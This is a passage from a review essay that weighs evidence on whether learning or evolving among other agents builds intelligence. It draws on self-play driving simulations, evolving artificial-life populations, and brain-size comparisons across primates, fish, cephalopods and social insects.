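This is the clearest case in this section of a benefit that lasts after the other agents are gone, but it comes from a single run. The solitary agents were also a weak baseline, since they had never got past the first tile. The experts had learned the task differently, with a penalty that started small and gradually increased. A well-chosen sequence of problems could therefore produce the same skill, although someone had to design that sequence.

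Ndousse and colleagues also tested their agents in a maze, a four-room building and a version of the task with four tiles, without retraining. Novices that had learned beside experts did much better than agents that had trained alone. But new experts were present in all three tests, so the results show an ability to learn from others rather than a general ability to solve mazes.

### Learning to drive among copies

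Since 2025, much of the work on joint training has moved to simulated traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a single neural network to drive every vehicle in worlds with up to 150 road users. The network learned from all of them at once. The road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres over a full training run, or about 9,500 years of driving.

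Copies of one network might all drive alike, so the researchers gave each vehicle its own size and its own weighting of the parts of the reward. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. No vehicle could observe another's settings, so the network had to learn to deal with unpredictable drivers. Merging several lanes into one was among the skills that took longest to learn, and the vehicles became reliable at it only after about 90 million kilometres.

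The network was trained without human driving data, but it beat the best specialized systems of the time on three standard tests. The other vehicles in these tests followed rules that were not used in its training. Its skill therefore carried over to new partners much better than the skill of the robots that evolved with clones, possibly because the network's copies had behaved so differently from one another.

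In another test, the simulated vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. The two figures are not equivalent, because every simulated vehicle was a copy of the same network with its settings adjusted for safety, whereas human drivers have to deal with strangers.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained vehicles alone in a simplified simulator, but only to find faults in their software. They did not compare these vehicles with the ones that trained together, so the study shows that self-play can produce a very good driver, but not that it is necessary.

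Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried the same self-play approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their two networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of test routes where the original scored between 92 and 99. Both networks were about a tenth of the original's size and had far less driving experience (57 years for one and 630 for the other), so the gap doesn't show that self-play is unreliable.

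Some mistakes had little to do with other drivers, such as when vehicles sometimes drove round the stop line in the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty for crossing a red light. Other mistakes suggest that the vehicles had come to rely on cooperative partners. When one of them pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle from the test program, both braked and then neither moved.

The researchers set up 63 encounters in which two copies of the network with 57 years of experience would have collided if neither had changed speed, and there were no collisions. But in 59 per cent of these encounters, the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, contrary to the traffic rules. Hiding the stop lines changed which vehicle gave way in only one case. The copies had developed their own conventions, which worked between them but could be dangerous among human drivers. *SPACeR*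 (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) indicates that learning among other agents is not enough to produce good driving without a variety of roads. All the networks trained without human data learned by self-play, among copies of themselves. When tested in rule-following traffic, those trained on ten maps scored 0.296 and were at fault in collisions in 42.8 per cent of tests, while those trained on 50,000 maps scored 0.893 and were at fault in 3.8 per cent.

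Half an hour of human driving data also helped when there were few maps, making up for some of the missing variety. With 100 maps, it raised the score from 0.577 to 0.661, while three hours of data raised it only to 0.629.

### Learning traffic compared with fixed traffic

Many researchers train driving networks in what *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) calls log-replay mode. One vehicle learns while the others replay recordings of human drivers (ghost partners) or follow hand-written rules (fixed agents). Comparing this method with self-play can help show whether it matters that the other agents are learning too, which the experiments with sound-coupled discs could not show.

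The car maker Xiaomi's report *DriveZero* (2026) includes such a comparison. In the first arm, only one vehicle learned. The surrounding vehicles replayed recordings in half of the simulated worlds and followed rules in the other half. In the self-play arm, the network that was learning also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The researchers tested both on six versions of a standard driving test:

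| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| One learner among replayed and rule-following traffic | 93.01 |
| Self-play, best of four versions | 93.11 |
| Self-play, other three versions | 92.24 to 92.40 |

The best self-play version scored higher than the single learner on three of the six tests and lower on the other three. Choosing the best of four versions gave self-play an advantage, so the 0.1-point difference is not evidence that learning traffic helped.

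The amount of training also differed. Self-play used twice as many updates but a quarter as many simulated worlds per update, so it used half as many worlds in total. But each world could contain 11 learning vehicles instead of one, so the self-play network may have trained on several times as much driving, although the single learner trained on more separate scenes.

The researchers attribute the small benefit to the test, in which the surrounding traffic follows rules and doesn't reward a vehicle for interacting more naturally. They use self-play for their real-world system because they expect it to prepare vehicles better for human drivers. This is plausible, but the published comparison doesn't test it. A test would need to put both networks among human drivers, or among varied learned drivers that neither had trained with.

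This result is compatible with the drone study, because racing drones gain by making their opponent fail, whereas most drivers try to avoid one another. A fixed set of vehicles may provide most of the practice a driver needs, while a racer that always meets the same opponent gains little by improving once it can win. But the drone study didn't test a fixed opponent, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from an opponent that kept learning.

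### Robot dogs and robot footballers

In 2026, researchers also began to add competition to large models that had already learned from demonstrations. In *CoMaTrack*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot dog to follow a person described in words while a second robot dog followed the same person and got in the way. Both started as copies of one such model, then learned by reinforcement with different rewards. The tracker's reward was highest at 2.25 metres from the person and its rival's at 1.25 metres, so the rival tended to push in between the tracker and the person.

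In a standard test with one person to follow and no rival dog, the tracker succeeded 92.1 per cent of the time. It beat earlier systems that used models more than twice as large and had learned alone by imitation. This suggests that a skill practised against a rival can remain useful without one. But the tracker also learned by reinforcement rather than imitation, so its lead doesn't show how much the rival contributed.

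Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a company announcement from September, describes a humanoid robot that learned to play football against recent versions of itself. According to Skild AI, the robot's only objective was to score. It could barely walk in the first simulated months, but later learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years, the company transferred the controller to a real robot and filmed it in a match.

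The robot started with a general model that Skild AI had trained on human videos and recordings of people controlling robots, among other data, so not all of these skills came from self-play. The company gives no win rates and describes no robot that practised alone, so outsiders cannot tell how well the robot plays or what the opponents added. A robot could learn to walk or get up alone, but it needs an opponent to learn to tackle or shield the ball. To measure the effect of opponents, the company could start two robots from the same general model and train one against copies of itself and the other against simple moving obstacles. It could then test both on an empty pitch and against a team that neither had met.

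## Large evolving populations without a set goal

Skild AI gave its robot footballer one objective, to score. Some researchers instead build worlds in which agents have no objective. An agent uses up energy as it lives. If it gathers enough food, it makes a copy of itself with small random changes, and if it runs out of energy, it dies. Fitness here means success in reproducing, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide which behaviour to reward. Channon and Damper wanted this kind of natural selection for Geb.

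The experimenter still influences the result by deciding how fast food grows and how much of it an agent needs to reproduce. But the number of agents rises and falls with the food supply, and the world never returns to its starting state, so each generation lives in the world its ancestors left behind.

### From Polyworld to thousands of agents

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) described an early world of this kind. Its organisms moved across a flat plain, and each saw an image of it from its own position. Their genes set the size and strength of their bodies and the layout of their neural networks, whose connections then changed through learning. They could eat, mate and fight, and their carcasses became food.

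Random organisms may die out before they evolve anything useful, so Polyworld could start by scoring them for eating, mating, moving and living a full life. The scoring stopped once a population could maintain its numbers by mating.

The largest simulations had over 300 organisms, and many of the successful populations behaved very simply. In one early world, whose edges wrapped around, the organisms ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. Others circled the edge of the world, where they found mates and the remains of earlier runners. In later simulations, some organisms fled or fought back when attacked, circled pieces of food or followed one another.

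Yaeger reported these behaviours from observation and did not compare populations of different sizes. But the organisms that ran straight ahead show that natural selection in a crowd doesn't always produce complex behaviour, and it may go no further than a simple strategy when one is enough.

By 2023, graphics processors could simulate much larger populations. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) evolved thousands of agents on a grid of about 100,000 squares. Food grew back faster near other food, so an agent that ate everything around it destroyed its own supply. Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations. In one of the surviving runs, some agents travelled across the map and ate whatever they met, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread.

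Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 evolved agents, each alone, in small worlds where food did not grow back. Nine of them ate more readily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. Consumption rose when the researchers let the agents reproduce during the test, and the researchers concluded that the presence of others made agents greedier. However, they measured the food eaten by the whole group, which could rise just because more agents were eating. Counting only what the original agent ate would show whether its own behaviour had changed.

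### Worlds from 64 to 1,024 squares across

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the size of the world. The researchers used square grids from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024, with one starting agent per 32 squares, so initial populations ranged from 128 to 32,768. The largest populations later exceeded 60,000. The researchers ran most settings four times, for up to 2 million time steps.

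Each agent has its own neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. The network has no memory, so an agent's action depends only on what it senses at that moment and on chance. The network also doesn't learn during the agent's lifetime, so all improvement comes from selection among mutated copies.

Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses water and energy. Biomass is the material of their bodies, and an agent can reproduce only when it has gathered enough extra biomass to give to a child. The total amount of biomass in the world never changes. Energy slowly grows on free biomass, and when an agent dies, everything it was carrying drops onto its square.

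### How deaths on land created a niche

These rules had an unexpected effect in a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other. In typical runs on the 256 × 256 grid, events went as follows:

1. Biomass and energy are scattered everywhere at the start. By step 5,000, the agents that started on land have died for lack of water, while those in the sea have multiplied.
2. Some agents stray from the sea onto the beach, cannot find their way back and die there. Their biomass stays on land.
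3. By step 50,000, the amount of free biomass on land has nearly doubled. The sea now has too little to support a large population, so the population shrinks.
4. If the agents have no sense of direction, this continues until almost all the biomass is on land. The last agent dies at around step 185,000.
5. If the agents have a compass, some of them start to travel inland at around step 150,000, eat and return to the water. By step 200,000 they have cleared the beach, and the population then remains largely stable to the end.

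The deaths on land therefore threatened the whole population but also left a lot of food for any agent that could reach it and get back. An agent needs no memory to make this journey because it senses how much water it carries. For example, its network could send it inland when it has plenty of water and towards the sea when it is running low.

The agents that made these journeys were responding to a change that earlier agents had caused. The dead agents influenced the living ones less directly than a partner or an opponent would, because they affected them only by moving the food. If the journeys evolved just as readily when an experimenter piled the biomass on the beach by hand, the other agents would have mattered only as a source of food.

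Bejjani and colleagues call the journeys "mining". They count a run as successful if the free biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak.

| World | Starting agents | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: runs that died out | With compass: average fall in land biomass | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: runs that died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 14% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
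| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 20% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 45% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 58% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 82% | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Mining appeared more consistently in larger worlds, but the first episode cleared a smaller share of the biomass, possibly because the land in a larger world extends further from the water. The result therefore doesn't show that agents in larger worlds were better at mining.

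Larger populations also took longer to die out. Without a compass, they lasted 55,000 to 90,000 steps in the 128 × 128 world, 110,000 to 185,000 in the 256 × 256 world and 280,000 to about 1.1 million in the 512 × 512 world. In the largest world, none had died out when the runs ended, though they might have later. A slower decline leaves more time for a solution to evolve. Aaron Walsman, who led the research, similarly says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from the researchers' institute, that larger populations are less likely to be wiped out by something harmful early on, so useful behaviour has more time to become established.

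How much the compass helped on other coastlines depended on their shape. On an island in the 512 × 512 world, mining evolved in all four runs with a compass and in three of four without one. The agents cleared about 95 per cent of the island's biomass with a compass and 39 per cent without. Around a lake, mining evolved in two of four runs both with and without a compass. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the compass is more useful on an island because an agent that keeps walking east or west always reaches water, whereas there is no such simple rule for finding a lake.

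### Whether mining began sooner in larger worlds

The paper's main text is inconsistent about timing. It reports that mining happens sooner in smaller worlds, then that larger worlds enable much faster discovery. The appendix analysis supports the second statement. It covers 192 runs, 64 in the 512 × 512 world and 128 in the 128 × 128 world, half with a compass and half without.

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens among the populations where it has not yet happened. The estimated ratio for mining was 6.07 in favour of the larger world, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.61 to 10.20. If 1 per cent of the small-world populations not yet mining started in a given period, about 6 per cent of the large-world populations not yet mining would be expected to start in the same period. Having a compass had a greater effect, with a ratio of about 35.

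Average starting times can make small worlds look faster than they are, because they leave out populations that never start mining. In the main experiment, mining began after about 40,000 steps on average in the 64 × 64 world and about 85,000 steps in the 256 × 256 world. But the 64 × 64 average comes from only two runs, since the other two populations never started.

The size of the hazard ratio is less certain than its direction. Populations in the smaller world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger one, and the paper does not make clear whether the comparison excludes populations after they died out. If it includes them until step 2 million, part of the sixfold difference reflects survival rather than speed of discovery, because extinct populations cannot discover anything.

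### Sight and attack

In another experiment, Bejjani and colleagues put agents in an ocean and allowed them to attack. In some populations, agents could see the 7 × 7 squares around them, while in others they had only a compass and a sense of their own square. An attack killed every agent in the 3 × 3 squares in front of the attacker, which could then eat what they were carrying.

In the 512 × 512 world, populations with sight averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind ones. Sighted agents spent 53 per cent of their time eating and 26 per cent moving, while blind agents spent 40 and 42 per cent. Sighted agents attacked less often, in 1.5 per cent of time steps rather than 4.5 per cent, but their kill rate was about 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for blind agents.

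The kill rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of attacks. One attack can kill several agents, so the rate can exceed 100 per cent, as it did for blind agents in one run in the 256 × 256 world. The researchers noticed that blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where even a badly aimed attack is likely to hit something, so a high rate does not necessarily indicate skilful hunting.

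The advantage of sight grew with the size of the world because blind agents did worse in larger worlds, while sighted agents were no more accurate. The kill rate for sighted agents stayed between 73 and 78 per cent on all four grids from 128 × 128 to 1,024 × 1,024. The average for blind agents fell from 85 per cent on the smallest grid to 24 per cent on the largest.

How often agents attacked also depended on how useful attacking was. When the researchers halved the damage in the 256 × 256 world, so that one attack no longer killed, attacks became rarer and less effective, and agents ate more often. Both the sighted and the blind agents lived among thousands of others, so these experiments measure the benefit of sight within a population, not whether agents benefit from living among others.

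### Number of agents or amount of space

In the main experiment, larger worlds had more agents, space and food, and any of these could explain why mining was more reliable there. Experiments in the appendices partly separate these factors. The researchers first kept the world at 256 × 256 and started it with between 128 and 8,192 agents, all with a compass. The starting number made no significant difference to how often mining evolved or populations died out. Within 50,000 steps, all the populations had converged on a similar size, set by the available resources. Populations that started with 128 agents later peaked at about 3,200 on average, and those that started with 8,192 peaked at about 4,000.

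The number of agents that a world can support seems to matter more. Raising the share of squares that started with biomass, while keeping the area the same, increased the average peak population in surviving runs from about 1,600 to 5,400. Mining also became more consistent and extinction less likely. More agents produce more mutations, so one of them is more likely to hit on a useful behaviour. However, extra biomass also makes life easier for each agent, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. A better test would compare a small, rich world with a large, poor one that supported the same number of agents.

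Perhaps a large world just behaves like many small ones side by side. To test this, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area and number of starting agents in three ways:

- **Four worlds of 512 × 512:** Mining evolved in all of them, and none of the populations died out.
- **Sixteen worlds of 256 × 256:** Mining evolved in 15.
- **Sixty-four worlds of 128 × 128:** Mining was unreliable, and many populations died out.

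The researchers reason that if a large world were equivalent to a collection of small ones, the share of runs with mining would be about the same in each case. They conclude that larger worlds have different dynamics. But a large world also gives evolution more chances within a single run. A 512 × 512 world has the area of 16 worlds of 128 × 128. If each of those had a 1 in 4 chance of discovering mining, the chance that at least one would do so is

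1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99

In a connected world, one discovery may be enough, because the successful agents' descendants can spread along the rest of the coast and resettle places where others have died out. The results show that connecting the space helps, but the reason could simply be that agents have more chances and can spread. Letting a few agents move between small worlds could test this. If mining then became as reliable as in one large world, the size of each world would matter less than the connection between them.

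A larger world could also make up for a poor choice of network. In the 256 × 256 world, every population with the smallest network died out, as did half of those with the largest. In the 512 × 512 world, populations with either network survived and consistently evolved mining. The researchers suggest that larger populations explore more possibilities, and that useful mutations take longer to spread across a large world, which preserves variety. This differs from the pair experiments, where a partner seemed to make up for a missing neuron, because all the agents here had company and only the scale changed.

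### Larger crowds of learners

In an earlier study, *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents to find food and water on a map and, in some experiments, to fight. Each agent earned 1 point for every time step it stayed alive, so the agents had a set goal, though a very general one. The study compared population sizes by capping the number of agents in a world at 16, 32, 64 or 128.

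Average lifespan is a poor way to compare these agents, because surviving among 128 competitors is harder than surviving among 16. The researchers therefore merged populations from two experiments in the same world and compared how long their members lived. Agents from the larger population always lived longer.

Up to 16 agents shared each neural network, so larger populations also had more networks, from one in the smallest to eight in the largest. The tests also took place in crowds, which favoured agents that had trained in them. Suarez and colleagues say that survival is trivial for a single agent in this world, so training mainly prepared the agents for competition.

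The researchers varied the number of agents and the number of networks separately on a single fixed map. Agents explored more of the map when there were more of them, because they spread out to avoid competition. With more networks, the groups tended to settle in different areas. But when agents trained on many different maps, populations of all sizes explored well. Varied surroundings could provide some of the same benefit as other agents, as in the experiments with creatures evolved on difficult ground.

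### Crowds compared with solitary learners

Comparing populations of different sizes shows how behaviour varies with scale. It is weaker evidence about the effect of evolving among other agents than a comparison with agents evolved alone, because even the smallest population contains other agents. A larger population may do better because it produces more mutations or is less likely to go extinct, rather than because of how its agents interact.

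Isolating agents is difficult in a world without a set goal, because an agent that succeeds soon has offspring around it. An experimenter could move each newborn to its own copy of the world and remove agents at random to keep the total number from growing, but none of these studies did so.

The closest comparison is *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents in crowds and then tested them alone. The agents learned from rewards and did not evolve. The researchers ran many copies of the same environment, called islands. If agents earned more reward on one island, more of them went there in later episodes, while the total number of agents stayed the same.

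In the main test, each agent is a young clam that can swim for up to 250 time steps. It can settle at any point, after which it never moves again and earns a reward at every step. Rich patches of food lie more than ten steps from its starting point, too far away to see from there. A clam on its own does best by swimming to one of these patches before settling.

A clam that trains alone is unlikely to discover this. If it earns 1 point per step after settling, it gets 240 points for settling at step 10 and 241 for settling at step 9. It therefore learns to settle earlier and earlier, until it settles at once and never finds the rich patches. Among other clams, settling at once works badly because clams whose shells touch earn nothing. The clams therefore learn to spread out, and if there are enough of them, some reach the rich patches.

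Agents trained on the crowded islands went to the rich patches even when tested alone. Agents trained alone with the same learning settings never did. An extra reward for curiosity helped solitary agents find the patches, but only occasionally. The racing drones trained in pairs in 2025 showed a similar advantage on the complex track with obstacles, where drones trained alone failed.

Leibo and colleagues also trained agents in fixed-size groups of 32. These agents found the food too, but less consistently, and they eventually went back to settling immediately. Agents could therefore find the food without a changing population, though a changing population seems to have helped them keep what they had learned.

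The task was especially suited to a crowd because the other clams pushed each learner in the direction it needed to explore. They may have done this without learning or even responding. The researchers could have tested this by training a solitary agent with empty shells around its starting point, gradually adding more so that it had to swim further. If it also learned to find the food, and still found it after the shells were removed, the benefit would have come from the lack of space rather than from other agents.

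## Animal evidence and the origins of intelligence

An experimenter can put a simulated clam in a crowd or leave it alone, but biologists have to work with the species that exist, so they usually compare the brains of animals that live in different kinds of group. Brain size is only a rough guide to ability, much like neural entropy in robots. But a large brain uses a lot of energy, so a species is unlikely to keep one unless it is useful. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of an adult's energy at rest and up to 66 per cent of a child's, according to *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022).

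### Group size and fruit in primates

The best-known evidence for the social brain hypothesis is a graph that Dunbar published in 1992. It plots average group size against neocortex ratio for 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species). The neocortex is involved in learning, memory and processing information, and the ratio is its size divided by the size of the rest of the brain. According to Alex DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, primates in larger groups had higher ratios, while the share of fruit in their diet was unrelated to the ratio.

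DeCasien later noticed that two studies of mating systems contradicted each other. Monogamous primates had the largest brains for their body size in one study, while species in which several males and several females live together had the largest in the other. Both research teams claimed that their results supported the social brain hypothesis, because researchers can argue that either arrangement is more demanding.

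DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used newer methods and a much larger sample than earlier studies, with more than 140 species according to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?*. They classified each species by diet, group size, social system and mating system. They controlled for body size and for shared ancestry, since related species may have large brains simply because their common ancestor did. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, and none of the three social measures predicted brain size.

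Fruit could matter because finding and extracting it takes intelligence, as the ecological brain hypothesis suggests. It also supplies more energy than leaves, which would help an animal fuel a large brain, whatever it used that brain for.

In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) replies that the studies finding no link with group size had tested what limits brain size, such as energy, rather than what selects for it. He compared up to 31 pairs of primate species and found that the species with the larger group tended to have the larger brain for its body size (r = 0.61). The correlation with fruit in the diet was weaker (r = 0.42). These results fit his earlier argument that group size drives brain size and diet follows. He thinks larger groups evolved as a defence against predators.

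The sample is small, and a correlation leaves the direction of cause uncertain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that brains that grew for some other reason might also allow animals to live in larger groups. Dunbar did test several causal orders statistically, and only the one from group size to brain size to body size was significant, but such a test can't rule out an unmeasured cause.

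Grabowski and colleagues object to the usual method of correcting for ancestry, because it treats each species as if it had adapted instantly to its present way of life. Their own model lets brain size move gradually towards an optimum:

dy = −α(y − θ)dt + b dx + σ dB

Here y is the logarithm of brain size, θ is its optimum for a species with a given diet and social life, α is the rate of adaptation, b dx is the effect of a change in body size, and σ dB is random change. On average, a lineage closes half the gap to its optimum in ln 2/α, the half-life. When the researchers looked for shifts in brain size without assuming a cause, they estimated the half-life at about 49 million years, though this estimate is very uncertain. If adaptation is that slow, the conditions that shaped a primate's brain may differ from those it lives in today.

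In a sample of 128 species, the best model of brain size included leaf eating, mating system and group size. Species with more complex social lives tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eating species tended to have smaller ones, perhaps because leaves take a lot of energy to digest. Together the three factors explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size. Body size explains about 80 per cent of the total variation, so the three factors explain roughly 6 per cent of it.

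Results also depend on which part of the brain researchers measure, and how. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar pooled 44 published analyses and found that social measures tended to go with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet tended to go with brain size relative to the body. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that the distance a primate travels each day, a sign of how hard it is to find food, predicted the size of the whole brain and of two regions at the front. Population density had about as large an effect as distance on one of those regions but no significant effect on the other.

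The primate evidence supports a role for both company and diet but does not show how much each contributed. A larger brain region also does not necessarily make an animal better at dealing with others. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* compared monkeys with very different social styles and found them similar in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or want.

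### Crowded fish and solitary octopuses

Comparing populations of one species avoids many of the differences between species. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares populations of a small cichlid from Lake Tanganyika that lives in empty snail shells. At one site, shells cover the lake bed and the fish live close together. At another, 14 kilometres away, shells lie more than ten metres apart on open sand.

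| | Dense shells | Scattered shells |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours within 50 cm | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Social acts per minute | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Feeding acts per minute | 0.56 | 0.58 |

At the average body weight, fish from the crowded site had brains about 17 per cent larger. The telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain. Feeding rates were similar, so a difference in diet is a less likely explanation.

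But with only two sites, any other difference between them could be responsible. The crowded fish lived on a bed of shells rather than open sand, so they had richer physical surroundings as well as more neighbours, just as the animats in crowded rooms had more moving obstacles. Fish brains also change considerably within a lifetime. Ma and colleagues measured wild adults, so the larger brains may have developed in response to neighbours without any genetic difference. Raising young from both populations alone and in groups would separate genetic differences from the effects of growing up with neighbours.

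Cephalopods such as octopuses and squid show that large brains can evolve without much social life. Most live alone and die after breeding once, and many eat their own kind. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, collected data on 79 species to test predictions registered in advance. Species that live on or near the sea floor had larger brains for their body size than those in open water, and species from shallower water had larger brains than those from deeper water. The researchers regard shallow sea floors as richer in food and more complex. Gregarious species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the data are also consistent with no difference (−0.26 on a standardized scale, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −0.60 to 0.17).

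Sorting species into solitary and gregarious is crude, and living in a school may not be very demanding for squid. Even so, cephalopods are hard to reconcile with the idea that large brains require a complex social life. Basava and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition overall, though most of the studies it covered were of primates, other mammals and birds.

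### A model of human brain evolution

Comparisons between species are of limited help with the human brain, which tripled in size in a single lineage. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a mathematical model of how it might have grown. The model follows a population of females:

1. At each age, a female divides her energy for growth among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body.
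2. Her brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills.
3. She uses these skills to overcome challenges, which gives her more energy.
4. The extra energy supports further growth and more offspring.
5. Over the generations, evolution changes how females divide their energy at each age.

The researchers tried different mixtures of four kinds of challenge and looked for the mixture that produced brains and bodies closest in size to those of modern humans.

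| Challenge | Example | Share in the best match | Effect of making it more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | Finding food alone | 60% | Larger brains |
| Together against nature | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Smaller brains |
| One individual against another | Manipulating a rival | About 0% | Larger or smaller brains, depending on how well learning pays |
| One pair against another | Competition between groups | 10% | Usually smaller brains, but even smaller bodies |

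The best match gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real average for women. The percentages describe how often females face each kind of challenge, not how much each kind contributed to human brain size. The cooperative challenges, 30 per cent of the total, made brains smaller because a female could rely on her partner's skills and put less into her own.

Competition did not produce human brain and body proportions either. When individuals competed and learning was highly beneficial, brains grew but bodies became too small, because energy was harder to obtain. Competition between groups combined with a lot of cooperation could start an arms race, but brain size then rose and fell repeatedly or collapsed. When competitors had large brains, growing a brain no longer brought enough benefit, and females reproduced early instead.

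Human-sized brains evolved only when additional skills kept bringing in substantially more energy. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible, because young people can keep learning from what others already know. Living with others might therefore have contributed to larger brains through teaching and imitation, even if cooperation and rivalry between people of the same age did not.

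Later versions keep these conclusions but change the account of selection. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, rebuilt the model to follow evolution step by step. In this version, brain size evolves as a by-product of selection for mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility in the model. When ecological conditions are difficult and learning continues to bring benefits, mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. This result follows partly from the simplifying assumption that a female's chance of survival is fixed, so her brain cannot improve it.

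The model also excludes Dunbar's explanation, that larger groups mainly protect primates from predators, because it holds survival fixed. Skills in the model serve only to obtain energy, so it leaves out any advantage in finding mates or protecting young.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the revised model with fossils. It matches adult brain and body sizes, but the researchers had chosen the mixture of challenges to produce that match, so the path to those sizes is a better test. The path to modern humans is fairly realistic, but the model's Neanderthals reach their final brain size much too early, and the brains of its *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling. The researchers have not yet compared the model systematically with rivals. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* argues instead that the evidence for ecological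 causes is relatively weak and that population density is more closely associated with human skull size than climate or parasites are.

### Smaller brains in company

*Distributed cognition and social brains* (O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues, 2015) compared 29 species of wasp and found that social species had smaller mushroom bodies, relative to the rest of the brain, than solitary ones. Insects use mushroom bodies for learning and memory. Among the social species, neither colony size nor the difference between queens and workers was associated with brain investment. The reduction therefore seems to have accompanied the move to colony life, not the later growth of colonies.

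In *The Distributed Brainpower of Social Insects* (Yong, 2015), O'Donnell explains that an insect colony is a giant family whose members, unlike baboons, have little need to keep track of alliances or outwit one another. They can also solve problems together by following simple rules. Dunbar accepted the finding and told Yong that there are "many routes to sociality". The article also describes earlier work indicating that this group of insects evolved large brains some 90 million years before large societies, so social life cannot have been the original cause of large brains.

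O'Donnell expected naked mole-rats, which also live in colonies with a queen, to follow the same pattern. Basava and colleagues cite a later study of African mole-rats in which solitary species had larger brains and more neurons, although differences in body size complicate the comparison.

Not all other insects show the pattern found in wasps. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (Perl, Coto and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 ant species that all eat mainly seeds and live in similar grassland. Species with larger colonies had larger brains, but only because their workers had larger bodies. Colony size predicted neither relative brain size nor how much energy the brain used. The researchers also review studies in which social life was associated with larger brains in some ants and bees and smaller brains in others.

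Division of labour may explain some of these differences. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* describes a prediction that brains should grow as small societies of individuals become more social, then shrink in large societies of specialists. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* reports that female orchid bees, which live in very small colonies and perform many tasks, have enlarged mushroom bodies compared with males, which fits the first part of the prediction. In *Differentiation of workers into soldiers is associated with a size reduction*, Valadares, Bueno da Silva and colleagues (2023) found that termite workers' higher brain centres shrink when they become soldiers and give up a wide range of tasks for defence alone. This resembles the second part of the prediction, but happens within a single lifetime.

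Human brains may also have shrunk during the last ten thousand years, as people took up farming and lived in larger settlements. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues cite skull studies from several parts of the world that found a greater reduction than smaller bodies would explain. The extent is disputed, and the studies didn't measure what people could do. The brain model also produces a late reduction, but it is only about 20 grams and happens around 180,000 years ago, much too early to match the one in the skull studies.

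One possible explanation is that settled life favoured less aggressive people. Domesticated animals, which people have bred to be tamer, also have smaller brains. Another is that individuals needed less intelligence because others could help them, which Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues call "smart phone, dumb user". A third, which they call "doing more with less", is that tools, institutions and other people let a smaller brain do the same work.

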